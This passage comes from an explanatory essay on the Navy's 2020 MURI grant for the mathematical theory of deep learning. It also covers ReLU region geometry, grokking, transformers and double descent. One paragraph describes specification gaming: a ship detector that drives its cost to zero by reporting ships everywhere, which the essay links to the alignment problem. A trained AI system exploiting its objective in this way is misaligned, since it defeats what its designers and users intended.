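# Defense Department MURI grants on the mathematical theory of deep learning

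## What the Navy asked for and whom it funded

The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) is a US Defense Department programme that pays teams of university scientists to do basic research across disciplines. In 2020 the Office of Naval Research (ONR), one of the programme's three sponsors, awarded a grant titled "Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning" to a team led by Richard Baraniuk, an electrical engineer at Rice University. The team set out to explain mathematically why deep learning, the technique behind most of today's artificial intelligence, works, and to use that explanation to predict what a given system will do.

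A deep network is a function made of many layers of simple units. Each unit takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The most common is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, a layer turns a list x into σ(Wx + b), where W holds the weights, b the constants and σ is the nonlinear function. The next layer does the same to that output. A large network has billions of weights, which are not set by hand.

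Training sets them. The designer collects examples, such as photographs with correct labels, and writes down a cost function, usually the average error over all n examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ error(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output for example i with weights w, and yᵢ is the correct output. Starting from random weights, the computer works out which small change to each weight would lower the cost, makes the change, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, estimates the change at each step from a small random batch of examples. Many designers also add weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

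Training fits a network to its examples, but users care about generalisation, which is how well the network does on data outside its training set. Textbook statistics gave reason to expect poor generalisation from a model with more adjustable weights than examples (an overparameterised model), because it can fit its data exactly, noise included. Deep networks are often overparameterised and often generalise well anyway. Baraniuk said in Rice University's press release on the award, *Researchers set sights on theory of deep learning* (2020), that virtually all the progress had come from "empirical observations, hacks and tricks".

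### How MURI picks its projects

Programme officers at ONR, the Army Research Office and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research write the topics, and universities compete for grants on them. The Department of Defense's *Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative* (2019) opened the competition for fiscal year 2020 with 26 topics. Ten were the Navy's, including deep learning, harvesting oxygen from the ocean and the physics of high-speed flows.

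Applicants first send a short white paper to the topic chief, the officer in charge of the topic, and then submit a full proposal. The topic chief reads the white paper, alone or with a panel, and tells applicants informally whether a full proposal is worthwhile. Sometimes the topic chief also suggests changes to the team. In 2019 white papers were due on 3 June, replies about two weeks later and full proposals on 13 September. Teams could submit a full proposal even if the reply was discouraging or they had not sent a white paper. Government scientists then judged the proposals on scientific merit, potential to advance understanding of the topic and relevance to defence, among other criteria. Only government staff could make the decisions, though outside advisers could comment. Few applicants win awards. For 2023, the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2023 Research Funding Awards* lists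 259 white papers, 90 full proposals and 31 awards.

A winning team gets funding for three years, which the government may choose to extend by two. Grants typically run at $1.25 million to $1.5 million a year. Only US universities can receive the money, so participating companies and defence laboratories must find their own funding. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2020 University Research Funding Awards* lists a total of $185 million for 26 teams, or about $7.1 million each over five years, subject to satisfactory progress and available funds.

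### Topic 3

Three ONR officers, Behzad Kamgar-Parsi, Reza Malek-Madani and Michael Shlesinger, were the chiefs of Topic 3, "Mathematical Methods for Deep Learning". According to the topic's background statement, deep learning had brought large advances in object and speech recognition, but nobody knew which classes of concepts a deep network can learn. Designers also had no principled way to choose an architecture, meaning the number and kind of layers and the connections between them. Nor could anyone explain why SGD works so well. A deep network's loss depends on an enormous number of weights and has many local minima, so a method that keeps heading downhill might be expected to end in a poor one, but in practice SGD tends to find a good one.

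ONR gave more weight to a gap in testing. Engineers check a network by running it on labelled examples, but the Department of Defense considered this an impractical way to establish how a system will perform in safety-critical use. If a network makes no mistakes on n independent test cases, the largest error rate p still plausible at 95 per cent confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases therefore takes about three million labelled cases without a mistake, and even then the result holds only for conditions like those of the test. ONR called empirical verification impossible for a deployed system that meets conditions outside its training, and for one that keeps learning by itself from unlabelled data, where "it is not even clear what to test the agent on".

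ONR therefore sought mathematical methods for designing deep networks, training them, analysing their performance and "predicting their behavior under different conditions with provable guarantees". Such a guarantee is a theorem with stated assumptions. One example would be a proof that the error on new data stays below a certain figure if the data have a certain structure and the network a certain size. Another would be a proof that no input in a given set can produce a forbidden output. ONR saw grounds for optimism in a few early results, including links between deep networks and partial differential equations, which physicists use to describe heat, waves and fluids.

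Eight research questions followed. In plainer words than the original, ONR wanted:

- (a) principled ways to find the architectures best suited to learning given concepts, and able to carry what they learn over to new ones;
- (b) ways to write the cost function so that the agent does not learn behaviour harmful to its user's goals;
- (c) training algorithms that are faster and more effective than SGD;
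- (d) automatic ways to organise data so that learning goes better and quicker;
- (e) ways to map a network onto logical or causal structures, for deeper inference and better explanations;
- (f) combinations of formal methods (mathematical proof about computing systems) with machine learning, to analyse what a network does;
- (g) effective statistical tests;
- (h) reliable estimates of how uncertain the agent's conclusions are.

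Item (b) concerns whether a network is learning the right thing, while the other items concern how well it learns or how well people can understand and check it. The cost function is the designer's main statement of what the network is for, and training lowers the cost by any route available. For example, a ship detector whose cost counts only missed ships can reach a cost of zero by reporting a ship in every patch of sea. Proving that training will reach the lowest cost would not fix this, and neither would perfectly predicting the detector's error on its own cost function. AI safety researchers treat this mismatch between the stated objective and the intended one as a central part of the alignment problem, and the Navy included it in a mathematics topic in 2019.

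ONR also said it was particularly interested in "4D scene understanding", meaning networks that follow complex visual activity in three dimensions over time. It limited each award to eight funded faculty members and an average of $1.5 million a year for five years.

### The team, the money and the dates

Baraniuk's team filled the quota exactly, with eight named investigators.

| Investigator | University, August 2020 | Field |
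|---|---|---|
| Richard Baraniuk (lead) | Rice | Signal processing and machine learning |
| Moshe Vardi | Rice | Formal methods |
| Rama Chellappa | Johns Hopkins | Computer vision |
| Ronald DeVore | Texas A&M | Approximation theory: how well simple pieces can imitate complicated functions |
| Thomas Goldstein | Maryland | Large-scale optimisation |
| Robert Nowak | Wisconsin–Madison | Statistical learning theory and signal processing |
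| Stanley Osher | UCLA | Nonlinear differential equations |
| Ryan Tibshirani | Carnegie Mellon | High-dimensional statistics |

Baraniuk announced three perspectives. The mathematical one concerns how millions of neurons fit together, which nobody understands even though a single neuron is easy to describe. He called this "local to global understanding". The statistical one concerns what happens when a network's inputs and its "knobs" vary at random, and whether theory can predict the network's performance as the knobs change. The third, under Vardi, is formal verification. Researchers in that field had spent about 40 years developing ways to reason about computing systems too complex to check part by part, and Vardi proposed to treat deep networks as such systems. Baraniuk wanted design principles like those in signal processing and control engineering, which let engineers predict a system's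 performance "before you build it".

Individual members had narrower aims. In *Tibshirani Receives Department of Defense MURI Award* (Kish, 2020), Tibshirani said he would study what sorts of trends a deep network can learn, as well as implicit regularisation, the tendency of a training method to pick simple solutions even when its objective doesn't require them. He hypothesised that this tendency limits a network's effective complexity, whatever its nominal size, and called a precise account of it one of the bigger open questions in the field. Goldstein's aims were more practical. According to the University of Maryland's *Goldstein Part of $7.5M MURI Award*, he hoped for networks that are easier to train, learn from smaller datasets, and make decisions people can understand and trust.

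The project fits Topic 3 well on architectures, formal methods, statistical testing and uncertainty. But when Rice, Maryland and Carnegie Mellon announced the award, none of them mentioned (b), cost functions that might teach a network the wrong behaviour. The team broke no promise, since the Department of Defense described its topics as a frame of reference and left applicants free to choose their approach. Still, from the start, no one had visibly taken on the part of the topic closest to alignment.

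Accounts of the award disagree on the amount and the number of universities. In March 2020 Kish reported $6 million over five years for six universities. In August Rice University announced $7.5 million for seven. The seventh was Johns Hopkins, which is also missing from the Department of Defense's official list of winners, *FY2020 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)*. Maryland's figures match Rice's, but Maryland adapted its article from the Rice release, so its figures don't independently confirm Rice's.

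Chellappa's move from Maryland to Johns Hopkins in 2020 very probably explains the seventh university, since his place on the team would have moved with him. The lead university's later figure of $7.5 million is more credible than Carnegie Mellon's $6 million because it exactly matches the Topic 3 ceiling of $1.5 million a year for five years. The lower figure would mean $1.2 million a year, slightly below the usual MURI range. It is unclear why Carnegie Mellon had that figure, but it may date from an earlier stage of the negotiation.

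Both sums assume that ONR exercised the two-year option. At an even rate, the three-year base alone would come to about $4.5 million. The only dated evidence I found of the award's length is *Neural Network Approximation*, a project page by DeVore's group at Texas A&M, which lists the grant as running from 2020 to 2023, exactly the base period. This doesn't rule out later funding, because the newest papers on the page date from 2022, when a careful grant-holder would have listed only the years ONR had committed to. Neither the award list nor the university announcements show whether ONR exercised the option. If it did, the award ran until 2025.

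### Other awards and the question of credit

The MURI lists for fiscal years 2018 to 2021, 2023 and 2024 contain no equivalent to the Rice award, though some projects come close. The closest in the Department of Defense's *FY2018 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* is Ufuk Topcu's project at the University of Texas on verifiable learning for control. In the same list, Osher leads a separate MURI on mean-field games, a mathematical theory of very large crowds of decision-makers. The Department of Defense's *FY2019 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* includes no project on the theory of neural networks.

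Three other winners of the 2020 competition worked on related problems, judging by their project titles. Insup Lee of the University of Pennsylvania received Army money for learning systems that withstand adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to an input meant to make a network err. Baraniuk's project, by contrast, concerned the ordinary behaviour of networks. George Karniadakis of Brown University received Air Force money for work on physics-informed neural networks, which are penalised during training for answers that violate a known differential equation. That project's title also mentions theory, but for problems where the equation itself provides a check on the network. Arthur Jaffe of Harvard led an Army project on certifiable automated reasoning, which also aimed at guarantees, but for machine reasoning rather than the behaviour of trained networks in general.

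Later awards moved further towards particular uses. The Department of Defense's *FY2021 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* lists Mario Sznaier's project on verifiable and robust AI, which uses control theory, and Jitendra Malik's on networks that learn to understand scenes, which is close to Topic 3's interest in vision. The closest project in the department's *FY2023 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* is Pulkit Agrawal's at MIT, on generalisation through memory-based computation. Its *FY2024 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* lists two projects on the theory of learning among many interacting agents and none on deep networks as such. ONR's topics for fiscal 2026, listed on Oregon State University's *Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative (MURI)* page, include the evaluation and monitoring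 of generative AI.

Civilian funders also supported this research. The National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation gave $10 million each to two collaborations, one led by the University of California, Berkeley, and the other, THEORINET, led by Johns Hopkins, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF, Simons Foundation partner to uncover foundations of deep learning*.

It is hard to credit a theorem about neural networks by Nowak, DeVore or Petrova to one grant, because each had at least two funders. A year after the Navy award, Nowak became head of a $900,000 National Science Foundation project on the same subject, which his university, Wisconsin–Madison, announced in *Nowak will lead project to investigate the mathematical underpinnings of deep learning* (2021). DeVore and his colleague Guergana Petrova, a local co-investigator on the MURI, had a grant from the same foundation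 programme for 2021 to 2024.

The acknowledgements in papers seldom settle this. In *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Boris Hanin, a co-author of DeVore and Petrova, thanks "an ONR MURI on Foundations of Deep Learning" without giving an award number, and also lists three National Science Foundation grants. His four co-authors had Italian or Luxembourg funding. Peter Bartlett, Andrea Montanari and Alexander Rakhlin wrote the survey *Deep learning* (2021) with support from the Berkeley-led collaboration, but Montanari also credits a different grant from ONR. Yi Ma's group likewise credits THEORINET, ONR and a further foundation grant in the book *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

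A paper on deep learning theory that acknowledges both ONR and a MURI may not come from a MURI on that subject. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023), a theoretical paper by a team with ties to Brown's robotics laboratory, acknowledges both, but the MURI is PERISCOPE, an older award to a Pennsylvania-led team. The annual lists therefore understate how much MURI money reached the subject, since projects with quite different titles can produce theorems about deep networks.

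ONR award numbers begin with N00014 followed by the fiscal year, which helps distinguish the Rice grant from others. PERISCOPE's number, N00014-17-1-2699, is from a different year, as are Montanari's, which has an 18 in that place, and Ma's, which has a 22. A paper that cites the Rice grant's number had an author funded by the Navy. It is harder to tell whether the result needed that money because, as Baraniuk said when Rice University announced the award, all the investigators had already been working on pieces of the problem.

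## The geometry of deep networks: how simple units combine into a complex function

The "local to global" problem that Baraniuk's team took on can be stated exactly for ReLU networks. Each ReLU unit is off when it outputs zero and on otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so it acts as one linear function plus a constant. The overall function is complex because different inputs turn on different units.

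In *Mad Max* (2018), two years before the Navy award, Randall Balestriero (now at Brown University) and Baraniuk described a network as an affine spline, a function made of flat pieces that meet without gaps. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk gave a more recent overview in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), which the Notices of the American Mathematical Society published in April 2025. They call deep networks "locally simple" but "globally complicated", and say this has slowed progress towards a rigorous theory. They acknowledge the Rice grant, number N00014-20-1-2787.

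### Regions and folds

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two units whose outputs it adds:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The first unit switches along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and the second along x₁ = x₂. These lines cut the plane into four linear regions, one for each on-off pattern.

| Units that are on | f(x) in that region |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| First only | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
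| Second only | x₁ − x₂ |
| Both | 2x₁ − 1 |

On each region r, a ReLU network computes f(x) = A_r x + b_r, where the matrix A_r and the constant b_r are specific to that region. Both follow from the weights. With one hidden layer, A_r = W₂D_rW₁, where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights of the two layers and D_r is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Each additional layer adds another D and another W to the product.

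A second-layer unit that switches on when f(x) exceeds 1/2 adds a new border. The border follows x₁ + x₂ = 3/2 where only the first unit is on, x₁ = 3/4 where both first-layer units are on, and x₁ − x₂ = 1/2 where only the second is on. These three pieces join end to end to form a single line that bends each time it crosses a first-layer border. The line splits three of the four existing regions, for a total of seven.

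Balestriero and colleagues explain that in large networks, too, a first-layer unit makes one flat cut through the input space, while a unit in a later layer makes a folded cut and can carve out regions that don't touch. Their formula for the angle of each fold becomes unwieldy beyond two layers.

As units are added, the regions soon become too many to list. DeVore, Petrova and Boris Hanin give the counts in a long survey, *Neural Network Approximation*. With two inputs, one layer of W units makes at most 1 + W + W(W − 1)/2 regions, or 5,051 for 100 units. If there are at least as many inputs as units, all 2ᵂ on-off patterns can occur, each in its own region. A layer of 200 units that reads the 784 pixels of a small image can therefore create 2²⁰⁰ regions, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

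The network's function can't vary independently on each region, though. Once the 100 lines in the plane are fixed, the functions that the one-layer network can produce lie in a space of 201 dimensions, even if the lines form all 5,051 regions.

### What depth adds

For x between 0 and 1, let h(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2). Its graph is a tent that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying h again to the output produces two tents. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, h(x) rises from 0 to 1, so h(h(x)) traces the first tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, h(x) falls from 1 to 0, so h(h(x)) traces the second. Two copies of h therefore give four linear pieces, and each further copy doubles the number. A network that composes k copies of h, using k layers of two units each, has 2ᵏ pieces.

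In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one breakpoint. A function with 2ᵏ pieces has 2ᵏ − 1 breakpoints, so the network needs at least that many units to represent it.

| Copies of h (k) | Linear pieces | Units in the deep network | Units needed in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 1,048,575 |

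*Neural Network Approximation* credits the example to the computer scientist Matus Telgarsky. The survey also states that a network with one input and L layers of W units can produce at most (W + 1)ᴸ breakpoints. The number of breakpoints can therefore grow exponentially with depth, but no faster.

The sawtooth is a special case, however, because its 1,024 pieces all come from the same few weights. A 20-unit network could not produce 1,024 pieces with arbitrary slopes and lengths. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova stress that deep networks can produce only a small subset of the piecewise linear functions with that many breakpoints, and that nobody has a good description of which ones. They list even the case of evenly spaced breakpoints as an open problem.

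### Efficient approximation and what training finds

Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova don't think this explains the success of deep learning, because polynomials, splines and wavelets can do the same. They ask how fast the error falls as the number of parameters grows, and for which functions networks do better than the older methods.

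Self-similar functions are one class that suits deep networks. Daubechies, DeVore and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Approximation of Refinable Functions*, studied functions that equal a weighted sum of half-width copies of themselves:

φ(x) = c₀φ(2x) + c₁φ(2x − 1) + … + c_N φ(2x − N)

A triangular bump is the simplest example, since it is the sum of three smaller triangles. Under standard conditions on the coefficients, the authors prove that a network of fixed width and depth proportional to n approximates φ with an error of at most Cλⁿ, where λ < 1, so each added block of layers cuts the error bound by the same factor.

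The proof constructs the network. A few layers extract the next binary digit of x, and that digit determines which of two fixed matrices multiplies the running result. After n digits, the network has carried out n rounds of the standard algorithm for computing φ. As with the tent function, depth lets the network reuse one small operation at ever finer scales.

The result matters because engineers build wavelets, the short waves they use to compress signals and images, from such functions. If n wavelet terms approximate a function with an error that shrinks like a power of 1/n, a network with roughly n log n parameters can match that rate, whichever wavelet family suits the function. The main theorem covers only functions of one variable, but products of one-variable functions extend the wavelet result to several variables. Daubechies and colleagues say that ONR contract N00014-20-1-278 supported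 DeVore and Petrova, which is almost certainly the Rice grant's number with its last digit missing.

These theorems show that good weights exist. The theorists pick those weights by hand, assuming full knowledge of the target function, whereas SGD has to find weights using only a finite set of examples. Efficient solutions can also be fragile. In the ten-layer sawtooth, each piece is less than a thousandth wide, so moving x by that amount can change the output from 0 to 1, as can changing the first weight from 2 to 2.002.

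DeVore, Hanin and Petrova find a general trade-off of this kind. The functions that a deep network can produce wind through the space of all functions so densely that some network lies close to almost any target. The same property makes good parameters hard to find by any stable method. They say it also undermines advance performance guarantees and estimates of uncertainty, both of which ONR had asked for in its 2019 call. They also left open how much efficiency a network must give up to be stable.

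Balestriero and colleagues reach a similar view from practice, that what counts is how a network "learns to approximate". They point to skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Networks with and without them can approximate the same functions, but those with them train faster and more reliably. One explanation comes from the spline view. With ReLU units and squared error, the loss is piecewise quadratic in the weights of any one layer, so near a given setting it looks like a round bowl, where gradient descent works well, or a narrow valley, where it works badly. Rudolf Riedi, Balestriero and Baraniuk proved that skip connections keep the ratio between the steepest and shallowest directions bounded, while plain convolutional networks have no such bound. The theorem describes the loss near one setting of the weights and does not show where a whole training run ends up.

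### Computing the regions exactly

10⁶⁰ regions are too many to list, but a two-dimensional slice of the input space contains a manageable number. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for computing every region on such a slice, for example the plane through three training images. On the slice, the border of each first-layer unit is a straight line. The program finds where these lines cross and searches the resulting graph for closed cells. Within each cell it can calculate A_r and b_r, so the second-layer borders are straight lines there too. It cuts the cell along them and repeats this for each later layer. In a two-class network, the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, is the border of the final unit, so the program also finds it exactly, up to rounding error.

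SplineCam's running time depends heavily on the network's depth. For a random one-layer network with 8 million parameters, it found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with many layers and 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to how finely a network divides its input space. On identical slices of that space, a fully connected network with 44,860 parameters had 318 regions when trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 1,364 when trained on a similar set of clothing pictures. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights all over the image, had slightly fewer parameters but 8,814 regions for the digits and 28,222 for the clothing.

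SplineCam can also generate images that lie exactly on a decision boundary. For one digit classifier, some images on the border between "2" and "3" were plainly threes, so the border was probably in the wrong place. An engineer could use this to find faults that a test set misses. But SplineCam is exact only on the slice. A digit image has 784 dimensions, and an input slightly off the slice may fall in a region that SplineCam never visited. To guarantee a property for every input in a full-dimensional set, researchers need the proof methods that Vardi's side of the project dealt with, which also split problems by the on-off states of units.

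### How regions move during training

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) applied SplineCam to networks at different stages of training. Grokking is the sudden improvement of a network on new data long after it has fitted its training examples. Other researchers first saw it in small networks that learned modular arithmetic. Humayun and his co-authors found a related effect, delayed robustness, in which a network that already classifies ordinary test images well becomes much harder to fool with adversarial images if training continues.

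A ResNet18, a common image classifier with skip connections, began to resist adversarial images after about 10,000 training steps on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. By 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on them as on ordinary test images. The same delay appeared in a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, in several convolutional networks, and in a small GPT-style model that predicted the next character of Shakespeare.

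To explain it, they measured what they call local complexity by marking out a tiny neighbourhood around each data point, usually along 25 random directions, and counting the units that switched inside it. When many units switch, the neighbourhood contains many small regions, and the function's slope changes often near that point. Local complexity often fell at first, rose while the network fitted its examples, then fell again as the regions moved away from the data and gathered at the decision boundary. In one digit network late in training, two windows on the boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, compared with 32,018 and 33,273 in two windows of the same size away from it. In another, training about 37 times longer than it took to fit the data halved the number of regions in the slice.

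This would explain the delay. When the regions around a training image are large and the slopes are gentle, small changes to the image have little effect, and the sharp turns occur where the class should change. The final fall in local complexity always came before the gain in robustness. Both tended to come earlier with wider networks, deeper networks or more data, and later with random labels, which force a network to memorise. But each of these changes alters much else about training, so the evidence suggests but does not prove that migration causes robustness. Robustness here means resistance to particular attacks, and a stronger attack might still succeed.

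The "always" in the title is too strong, even by the paper's own results. Batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each unit during training, removed or greatly delayed the effect. Balestriero and Baraniuk had already proved that it pulls region borders towards the training data, the opposite of late migration. This exception is large, because Humayun and colleagues describe batch normalisation as nearly universal in high-performing networks. On delayed generalisation, the original form of grokking, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that four of five two-layer networks grokked within 400,000 steps, but none of five four-layer networks did. The four-layer networks might have grokked later, but engineers can make little use of a prediction with no time limit.

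Approximation theory explains why regions should end up at the decision boundary, where the function has to bend, but no theory explains why the regions move there so late. Balestriero and colleagues suggest, as a direction for research, adding local complexity to the cost function so that networks become smooth sooner.

### Theory as a guide to design

Some team members used mathematics to design networks. *MomentumRNN* (Nguyen, Bertozzi, Baraniuk, Osher and colleagues, 2020) modifies recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary h. The usual update is hₜ = σ(Uhₜ₋₁ + Wxₜ), where xₜ is the new item. This resembles a step of gradient descent, with the new item in the role of the gradient. Gradient descent is often faster with momentum, a decaying sum of past steps, so the team added momentum to the network: vₜ = μvₜ₋₁ + sWxₜ and hₜ = σ(Uhₜ₋₁ + vₜ).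 On digits read pixel by pixel in scrambled order, the change raised the accuracy of a standard recurrent network from about 92.3 to 94.7 per cent and cut the time needed to reach the old accuracy from 767 minutes to 551. On a language task the gain was small. A version based on Adam, a more elaborate training method, needed only 225 minutes on the digits but did worse than the standard network on language. The analogy therefore led to a useful design but did not predict where each version would work, and the paper leaves the reason for the speed-up to future theory. Its acknowledgements list other ONR grants but not the MURI, so this is team members' work rather than a product of the award.

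### The problem of transformers

The spline picture doesn't exactly fit transformers, the networks behind language models. A transformer's attention layers mix information between words using the softmax function, which turns scores into smoothly varying weights. Its feed-forward layers then process each word separately, much like the networks above, but often with smooth versions of the ReLU. A smooth curved function has no linear regions. Even if one replaced every smooth part with a piecewise linear one, a model with billions of weights would have far too many regions to list.

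Balestriero and colleagues reply that most of a transformer's weights are in the feed-forward layers, where their methods apply, and that researchers can estimate local complexity there even in very large models. For smooth units, they rely on earlier work that treats a unit's on-off state as probabilistic. The Shakespeare model gives some support, since its feed-forward layers used smooth units and still showed the late fall in local complexity, but it was tiny by current standards. The share of weights is also a weak argument, because attention determines which points reach the feed-forward layers, so a map of those layers alone doesn't describe the whole model.

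*Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2023), which Balestriero co-wrote, links attention to the feed-forward part of the model. The number of feed-forward regions that attention's output can reach grows exponentially with the output's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies. Balestriero and his co-authors used such geometric quantities to detect toxic text.

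Others have looked for linearity in the whole model. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a single matrix to reproduce the output of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models for a given input, with a relative error of about one in a million. Computing the matrix requires holding parts of the calculation, such as the attention weights, fixed at their values for that input. A ReLU network's A_r holds throughout its region, but this matrix comes with no region, and a slightly different prompt needs a new one. The matrix may help explain the model's answer to one prompt, but it can't predict the answer to another.

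Another approach replaces the smooth function with a piecewise linear limit. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) does this for attention using tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics in which taking the maximum takes the place of addition. The method relies on the fact that t·log(e^(a/t) + e^(b/t)) approaches the larger of a and b as t shrinks to zero. For a = 1 and b = 0, the expression is about 1.31 at t = 1 and 1.000005 at t = 0.1. Researchers can count the linear regions of the limit, but a real model runs at a fixed t, and how well the count describes the model depends on how sharply its attention picks out single words.

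*On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) instead shows that transformers can closely imitate maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. The number of linear regions a transformer can attain this way grows exponentially with its depth. The advantage of depth in the tent example therefore carries over to transformers. The same limitation also applies, because the theorem shows only that some choice of weights can produce these regions, and training may never reach those weights.

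## The statistics of training: why networks that fit their data exactly can still generalise

In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained state-of-the-art networks on examples with random labels, and the networks fit the labels perfectly. They could have memorised real labels in the same way without learning anything useful. Every perfect fit has zero training error, so when a network generalises, something other than training error must have favoured a fit that works on new data.

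Tibshirani's candidate explanation was implicit regularisation, a tendency towards simple solutions that comes from training itself rather than from an explicit penalty such as weight decay.

### Double descent in least squares

In linear regression, this push can be described exactly. Suppose the only training example has two features, both equal to 1, and the label 2. The coefficients (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit it exactly. Because the features are equal, gradient descent from (0, 0) changes both coefficients by the same amount at every step, so it ends at (1, 1). This is called the minimum-norm fit, because it has the smallest sum of squared coefficients of all the exact fits.

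The same happens with more examples. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the coefficients, and only one exact fit is a sum of such multiples. Every other exact fit has an extra component that makes the coefficients larger without changing any prediction on the training set. The loss function does not penalise large coefficients, so only the algorithm and its starting point keep them small.

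A year before the Navy award, Tibshirani and three co-authors calculated how well this fit predicts. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, assume that each label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance s². In their simplest case the features are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and the squares of the true coefficients add up to r². Let g be the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. The excess error is the average squared gap between the prediction for a new input and the noiseless answer. For large datasets, it approaches

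s²g/(1 − g) if g < 1

r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) if g > 1

With s² = 1 and r² = 5, the formulas give these values:

| g | Error from missed signal | Error from fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

The error peaks where the number of parameters equals the number of examples. There, usually only one set of coefficients fits the data, so the regression has to reproduce the noise, even if that requires large errors in the coefficients. Some combinations of features hardly vary in the training set. If such a combination has the value 0.1 in an example whose label is off by 1, the fit needs a coefficient error of 10 to match that label. On a new input where the combination has the value 1, the prediction is then off by 10.

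Beyond the peak there are many exact fits, and the minimum-norm fit spreads the noise across all the coefficients. If there is one training example, with p features all equal to 1 and a label that is off by 1, each coefficient is off by 1/p and their squared errors add up to 1/p. Adding parameters therefore reduces the error caused by noise, the opposite of what the textbook account predicts.

In this case, though, adding parameters never beats the best small model. With n examples, the data determine the coefficients in only n of the p directions. Because the features are uncorrelated, the examples contain no information about the other directions, and the minimum-norm fit puts zero there, so it misses a share 1 − 1/g of the signal. With r² = 5, the lowest error beyond the peak is about 3.5, near g = 1.8. After that the error rises towards 5, the error of a model that always predicts zero.

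The comparison favours small models because the formula assumes that even the smallest includes every relevant feature. Hastie and colleagues also study regressions that omit some relevant features. In these, adding parameters can capture more of the signal, and the lowest error can lie beyond the peak. More parameters help most when all the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. Each new feature then gives more information about the same variables, and in natural versions of this model the error keeps falling as the number of parameters grows without limit. Pixels in a photograph are plausibly closer to this case than to the case of uncorrelated features.

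Whether explicit regularisation helps depends on the same distinction. With uncorrelated features, a well-chosen penalty on the squared coefficients outperforms the minimum-norm fit at every g. With a few hidden variables and very many features, the best penalty shrinks to zero, so implicit regularisation is enough.

Researchers had already seen a similar curve in neural networks, called double descent. As a network grows, its test error first falls, then rises to a peak at the size where the network can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk survey the theory that grew out of this in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021), since updated to cover work up to 2026. They consider the core theory of linear models well developed, but say that a comprehensive theory of overparameterised deep networks "remains elusive". They also call the right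 definition of a learned model's complexity an open question, so Tibshirani's "effective complexity" still lacks an agreed measure.

The linear formulas apply to a network only if training barely changes its weights. The output is then roughly linear in those small changes, and each weight acts as the coefficient of a fixed feature. Theorists call this lazy training. Hastie and colleagues caution that networks normally learn their features during training, which could change the results considerably.

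### What weight decay favours

Even an explicit penalty can have effects that aren't obvious from its formula. In *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, Parhi and Nowak (2021) worked out the effect of one such penalty, weight decay, in a network with one hidden layer. They acknowledge the Rice grant by its full number, so the paper is a product of the award.

A hidden unit contributes v·ReLU(w·x − b) to the output, where w holds its input weights and v is its output weight. Multiplying w and b by a positive number and dividing v by the same number leaves this function unchanged but changes the unit's weight-decay penalty, which is proportional to ½(v² + |w|²), where |w| is the length of w. For v = 8 and |w| = 2, this expression equals 34. Rescaling to v = 4 and |w| = 4 lowers it to 16. No rescaling can lower it further, because it is never less than |v||w|, which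 rescaling leaves unchanged, and the two are equal when |v| = |w|.

At the minimum of the total objective, every unit is balanced in this way, so weight decay amounts to a penalty on the sum of |v||w| over the units. The product |v||w| measures how sharply the function bends where the unit switches on, at the border between two linear regions.

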